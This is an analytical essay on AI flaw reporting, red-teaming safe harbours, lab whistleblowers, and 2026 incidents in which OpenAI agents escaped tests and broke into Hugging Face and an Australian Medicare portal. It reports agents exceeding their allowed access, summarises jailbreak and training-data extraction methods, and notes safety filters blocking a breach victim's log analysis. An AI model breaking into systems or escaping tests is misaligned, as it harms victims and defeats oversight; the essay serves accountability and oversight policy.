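*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these testers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

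The promise not to suspend researchers' accounts matters more in practice, since companies rarely sue AI researchers but can easily suspend them. It is also harder to keep, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon sends the same prompts as someone checking whether the model gives such help, and an automated filter can't tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Advance vetting seems right for the most dangerous subjects. An appeal should be enough for tests of bias or privacy, where a mistaken approval does little damage.

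Someone other than the company also has to decide what counts as good faith. A lab with the final say could withdraw its protection after an embarrassing discovery, when the researcher needs it.

Governments have offered only partial help. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't bind companies, and it is unclear whether "security" covers testing a model for dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought many of the obstacles came from terms of service. An exemption would not have required companies to restore suspended accounts.

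Labs pay outsiders to find some flaws. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. Both companies chose the participants, and OpenAI required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes probably find serious flaws faster than an open inbox would, but they can't replace a channel for flaws that a company would rather not hear about, because the company decides what is tested and may control what testers can publish.

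A flaw may also affect several companies. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that strings of odd-looking text built to defeat the safeguards of freely available models often worked on other companies' commercial models too. To report such a flaw, a researcher has to find the right contact at every lab. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw-report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected. Software security has had such centres since the late 1980s.

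### What makes a report quick to check

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave a good example of a checkable report in 2023. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began printing passages memorised in training, some containing real people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries, and confirmed the memorisation by matching the passages to text already on the web. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

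OpenAI could check this claim in minutes by typing in the same request. (The outlet 404 Media later found that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as possible violations of its terms, so anyone who repeated the test to see whether the flaw was fixed risked breaking the rules.)

Many flaws appear only some of the time, so a report should include how often they appear. Suppose a dangerous answer appears in 3% of attempts. An analyst who tries the prompt ten times has a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74) and may conclude that the researcher was wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the analyst needs 99 attempts. A researcher who writes "6 times in 200 attempts" gives the recipient the information to work out how many attempts to make.

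The other useful contents follow from what the recipient has to do:

- the exact prompts and steps, in order, including any files or tools the model could use
- the model's full version name, its settings and the date, because companies update models often and a flaw may vanish or change
- unedited logs with times and request numbers, which let the company find the same exchange in its own records
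- evidence of harm, such as a medical record or a bank statement, kept apart from the reporter's opinion about the cause

A victim often can't reproduce the incident and shouldn't have to, because the company can look it up from the time, the account used and a saved copy of the conversation. If a flaw makes a model produce weapons instructions, the report should describe the output but omit the instructions until the recipient provides a secure way to send them.

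The forms that the state laws prescribe ask for almost none of this evidence. California's form requires a member of the public to explain why an event is a critical safety incident and to say whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, which an outsider usually can't know. The law doesn't require the form to ask for prompts, versions or logs. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the Commerce Department add questions. California's office could improve its portal by adding a few optional fields for this evidence, and could then prioritize the reports that include it.

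### Public databases of incidents

People who only want an event on record can submit it to the AI Incident Database, where editors review submissions and group news stories about the same event. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. The OECD runs a larger monitor, which uses software to scan more than 150,000 news articles a day and finds several hundred AI incidents a month.

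The difference in volume comes largely from method. Software is faster and finds more events than editors do, but it can misread an article or count one event twice. The operators of both kinds of database rely mostly on journalism and can't demand a company's logs. Because of that reliance on journalism, the databases contain many reports of deepfake scams and car crashes but few of failures inside labs, which reporters can't see.

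The totals are weak evidence of whether AI is becoming safer. If incidents rose from 300 to 450 in a year while use of AI doubled, the incident rate would have fallen by a quarter. A rise could also mean that newspapers had become more interested in AI failures. Like aviation's voluntary reports, the databases are better at showing that a type of failure exists than how common it is.

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 questions, seven of them compulsory, so that countries could compare their records. It distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which plausibly could. The agent that left its test environment would be a hazard. A regulator that adopted these terms would have a category for the events that the state laws leave out. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to file a report.

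### Burden, secrecy and duplication

Companies' objection that reporting takes engineers away from fixing the problem is weak under the current definitions. If a dozen companies each filed 20 reports a year and spent 40 hours on each, the total would be 9,600 hours, or about five full-time jobs across the industry, and most companies will file far fewer than 20. The objection would be much stronger if the law covered every attempt by an agent to do something forbidden, since a lab that runs thousands of agents might see hundreds of blocked attempts a day. Companies could report actual escapes within days and send monthly counts of the rest, which would also spare the regulator the over-reporting that banks produced.

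The worry about secrecy is more serious. A report may explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, and an office that collects such reports from every lab would attract spies. California's legislature gave this danger as its reason for exempting the reports from public records law. The office can reduce the risk by limiting access to the reports and by asking for working attack methods only if it intends to test them.

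Even when a report is confidential, its lessons can be shared. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish, as the ChatGPT researchers did. That works for a model that runs on the company's own computers. If the weights are public, the company can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so waiting achieves less and some details may have to stay private indefinitely. Even then, an agency can warn other labs about the type of failure.

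The FRONTIER Act responds to complaints about duplicate reporting. From 2028, one serious incident could require reports to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU, each with its own form. Each additional report also increases the risk of a leak. However, the states' definitions are so similar that a company could write one account and send it to all three states within the 72-hour deadline.

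California and New York already let their offices accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, though New York still requires a copy of the report. No such federal rule exists yet. If Congress creates one, this approach would remove most of the duplicate work, and the states could resume their own reporting if the federal rule were weakened. The FRONTIER Act would remove that fallback, so whether anyone acted on a company's report would depend on the staff and will of one office in the Commerce Department.

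## Alarms raised about AI labs, 2024 to 2026

Most of these laws are too new to have much of a track record. Since 2024, people have raised alarms about AI labs mainly with managers, journalists and the public, and nearly all of those alarms concerned OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month.

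Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He couldn't know whether OpenAI would take it. If he thought the chance was one in two, his expected loss was about $1 million, far more than most whistleblowers could afford.

Readers didn't need to rely on his sacrifice as evidence, because Piper had seen the contracts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. About a week after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

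Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million matters more for judging his other claims, most of which he made without a supporting document. He told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed after publication that it had run the test without the board's prior review. Kokotajlo also told the paper that he saw a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he believed this, but much weaker evidence that the figure is right.

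### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

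Six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This fits the fear of retaliation the letter describes, but it also meant readers couldn't tell what those six knew or how much they were risking.

The letter's signatories described the dangers in general terms, so an outsider could check little beyond the contracts. OpenAI answered that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Four months later, it published its Raising Concerns Policy. The letter may have contributed to that, as may the bad press over the exit agreements and a complaint to the SEC.

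*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had written to the SEC's chair to complain about OpenAI's employee agreements. They said the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators and to give up any whistleblower award. They asked the SEC to demand every such contract and to fine OpenAI for each improper one.

Focusing the complaint on OpenAI's contracts was shrewd. The SEC has no authority over dangerous AI models, but it does enforce Rule 21F-17 against contracts that gag whistleblowers, and it can review a contract quickly. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

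The SEC wouldn't say whether it had received the complaint. It normally keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so its silence doesn't show whether it examined the contracts. Newspaper coverage, by contrast, led OpenAI to change its exit agreements in about a week.

### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two months later, he said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He said he sent the memo to some board members after a security incident, and that HR gave him a formal warning.

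OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. He had shared a planning document with three outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts first and that colleagues often asked outsiders for feedback this way. He also said the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of its security.

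In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public or the police. The company said it had dealt with the incident before Aschenbrenner joined. The story gives some support to his general worry but doesn't show why he lost his job.

Even if his account of the conversation is accurate, he probably had no retaliation claim in 2024, because weak security is not in itself illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would explicitly cover a report like his.

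In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. *The Wall Street Journal* identified the product as a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone.

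Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, present the case as part of a pattern. The timing is suspicious, but the dismissal could have followed the objection by coincidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might pursue a genuine complaint more eagerly against someone who has become inconvenient. An outsider would need the personnel file and the dates of the emails to judge, and OpenAI holds both.

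SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because harm to children from a chatbot falls far below its threshold for a catastrophe. California's general law might have, if she had reasonable cause to think the launch would break a law. In that case the courts would presume retaliation, since OpenAI dismissed her within 90 days, and the company would have to produce its evidence.

Other employees may have made reports under SB 53 without the public knowing, because the attorney general has not yet had to publish even a summary of them.

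### A resignation essay

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that its failures would do more damage as its models became more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests.

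By then OpenAI had admitted to those failures, so readers could confirm the factual part of his argument, though not his forecast, without trusting him. His main contribution was the judgement, from someone who had seen the safety work up close, that the known incidents came from how the company operates and not from bad luck.

Robinson praised his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who try to make good choices. This makes it less likely that his criticism came from a grudge. It also makes the criticism more informative, because it comes from someone sympathetic to them.

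He gave up his job, though people leave AI labs for many reasons and often have other offers. Because he resigned first, the lab could not fire him for raising the alarm. But he also lost access to new evidence, and without it a former employee's warning can go out of date within months.

### A complaint built from public documents

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 without relying on an inside source. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their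 abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests.

The dispute therefore involves two questions, one easier for an outsider to answer than the other. Anyone can read the framework and decide whether it mentions autonomy as a condition. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

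Whether the model was autonomous is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but only someone with access to the tests could refute it.

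OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if it had published its interpretation before it had a model to release. A duty to follow a framework does little to constrain a company that can settle every ambiguity in its own favour on launch day. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks, so OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the release.

Like Harry Markopolos, the Midas Project risked little by complaining, but this hardly matters when the argument rests on documents that anyone can read.

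The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Unlike a petitioner to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Midas Project has no right to an answer.

### An evaluator who saw the private version

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to material that the Midas Project lacked. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave Anthropic's safeguards and training much less credit for the low risk, and it doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

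Some of METR's evidence came from examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine them, so they have to trust METR on this part of the review.

There are good reasons to take METR's criticisms of Anthropic seriously. METR agreed with the company's main conclusion, which a group trying to embarrass it would have had little reason to do. METR also depends on labs for access, so it had something to lose by criticising one. That dependence could make an evaluator too gentle, but this would be a reason to give METR's criticisms more weight and its agreement less.

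Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR examples that counted against it. If labs regret such openness, they can show the next evaluator less or end its access.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, raised the alarm that set off most of the official activity in 2026, after discovering in July that someone had broken into its systems. It disclosed the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder, an AI agent, had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with its public models and datasets.

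Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, but it didn't know which model was behind them or who was running it. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible and that the agent had escaped from a security test. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) covered the admission the next day.

More details followed slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed, and that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post and promised more after an internal review. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that by July 30 OpenAI had also disclosed the agent's access to four other public services. The first announcement had made the incident look smaller than it was.

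When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A smaller victim might not have been able to do that, and would have had a weaker case to take to the police. AI companies could help by exempting verified victims from these filters.

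Hugging Face's report was easy to believe because the company had the logs and was admitting to its own security failure, which is embarrassing for a company that stores other people's work.

### The Medicare portal

The second major incident happened before the break-in at Hugging Face but came to light much later. On June 19, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released at a senator's request.

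| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
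| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity and AI safety officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of past tests and training that covered billions of agent runs. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) starts its explanation of when the company became aware of the breach with the Hugging Face incident, so an alarm from one victim seems to have prompted the search that found another. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the breach before OpenAI emailed the agency.

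OpenAI then waited at least 29 days. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, starting on August 12, would have brought the email forward by 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed.

The email went to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. The sender described a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and reported finding no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Staff found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and a weekend then passed before they started to test the claim. A phone call to a senior official would have saved several days.

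The agency could check the report fairly easily because the flaw was in its own website. It confirmed the flaw five days after the email, and took almost another five days to tell more senior officials. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it had notified the government unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI first said it had notified the organisations concerned and was giving them technical information. It apologised on September 28.

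In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted to the inquiry that its first responses "fell short".

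The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the episode. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but its later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for deliberate attacks but had not been designed for an AI company whose agent had broken in by itself. Staff weren't sure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

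In November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, among other options, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation could follow in 2027.

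OpenAI reported a breach that Australia might never have discovered, and then faced a criminal inquiry, a parliamentary hearing and the prospect of new penalties. Albanese was right to object to the delay. But another lab's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to say nothing, unless Australia punishes concealment much more heavily than an accidental breach.

### What the authorities in America and Europe did

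Attorneys general from 15 US states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, saying the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They demanded that OpenAI preserve every relevant record, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

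The demand to preserve records is probably the most useful, because later investigators can do little without the logs. The demand to protect employees is also unusual, because the attorneys general were treating staff as a source of evidence about an incident the company had already admitted. But a letter doesn't give employees any new legal rights.

None of the three states with laws on frontier AI signed the letter. Only California's law was in force at the time, and it probably didn't require OpenAI to report a break-in that injured nobody, unless the agent had also deceived the company. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

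The Federal Trade Commission also relied on general consumer law in an inquiry that began in the summer. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena can require the companies to hand over material they haven't volunteered, including internal warnings from staff.

The European Commission moved more slowly but has stronger powers over AI models. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their agents. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, almost five months after Hugging Face's disclosure. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such tests as research, and both break-ins happened while OpenAI was still training or testing its models.

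### Nineteen published cases

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI began to publish accounts of its agents' misbehaviour. In September it released six, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

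In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four brought the total to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

The published cases are believable, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing stories about itself, but they may be incomplete. OpenAI decided which events counted, how serious they were and how much to reveal, and nobody outside the company could compare its list with the logs.

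The publications put pressure on other developers. A lab that has published nothing might have safer agents, or it might not have looked as hard. Customers and journalists who count incidents could easily punish the more open company. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking every lab to run the same kind of search and describe how they did it.

### Alarms nobody raised

Almost all the named insiders in these cases worked for OpenAI. OpenAI may be more dangerous than its rivals or treat its staff worse, but its staff may also be more willing to speak, or journalists may pay more attention to it. The cases don't show which of these explanations are right, because nobody knows how many people at each lab had a concern and kept quiet.

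The exit agreements barred former employees who signed them from criticising the company or explaining why they weren't criticising it. An outsider who saw few complaints could reasonably have thought that most people left happy. The public learned otherwise because at least one person refused to sign.

AIWI has collected more anonymous disclosures than named ones, so named cases are also only part of the record. Concerns that employees raise only inside a company rarely become public, whether managers resolve or suppress them.

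The cases also don't show how common false reports are. No court or regulator has found that anyone who raised these alarms lied, but an employee who invents a danger may convince nobody, and the claim may never reach a newspaper.

A regulator could estimate the number of missing incidents if two groups searched for them independently. Suppose OpenAI's own search finds 19 incidents, an outside auditor's search of the same logs finds ten, and five appear on both lists. OpenAI has then found half of the auditor's incidents. If it found half of all incidents too, the true total is about 38:

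19 × 10 / 5 = 38

Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It underestimates the total if both groups tend to notice the same obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones. It also can't count fears that an engineer never wrote down. To count those, a regulator would need something like the garbled survey of garment workers, with enough respondents to be accurate.

### How believable the reports were

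The table applies Lupia and McCubbins's four conditions to each report, from the recipient's point of view. The scores are rough judgements. "Partly" in the column on lying usually means that a liar would have risked being sued, losing their job or damaging their reputation, but would not have faced a specific legal penalty.

| Report and main recipient | Did the reporter give something up? | Would lying bring a penalty? | Did the reporter want what the recipient wanted? | Could the recipient check it? |
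|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo on exit agreements, to the press | Yes, risked nearly $2 million | Partly | Partly | Yes, from the contracts |
| "Right to Warn" letter, to AI companies and the public | Partly, six hid their names | Partly | Partly | Partly, the contracts but not the forecasts |
| Complaint about OpenAI's contracts, to the SEC | Unknown | Yes, lying to a federal agency is a crime | Partly, an award was possible | Yes, from the contracts |
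| Aschenbrenner's security memo, to the board | Partly, risked his job | Partly | Mostly | Yes, by testing the security |
| Safety executive's objections, inside OpenAI | Partly, risked her job | Partly | Unclear | Partly, the product but not its future effects |
| Robinson's essay, to the public | Yes, left his job | Partly | Mostly | Partly, the incidents but not the forecast |
| Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex, to the public | No | Partly | Partly | Partly, the wording but not the model's autonomy |
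| METR on Anthropic's risk report, to the public | Partly, risked future access | Partly | Mostly | Partly, some examples are secret |
| Hugging Face on the break-in, to police and the public | Yes, admitted a security failure | Yes, for a false police report | Mostly | Yes, from its logs |
| OpenAI on the Medicare breach, to Services Australia | Yes, exposed itself to investigation | Partly | Partly | Yes, the agency found the flaw |
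| OpenAI's 19 cases, to the public | Partly, bad publicity | Partly | Partly | No, OpenAI holds the logs |
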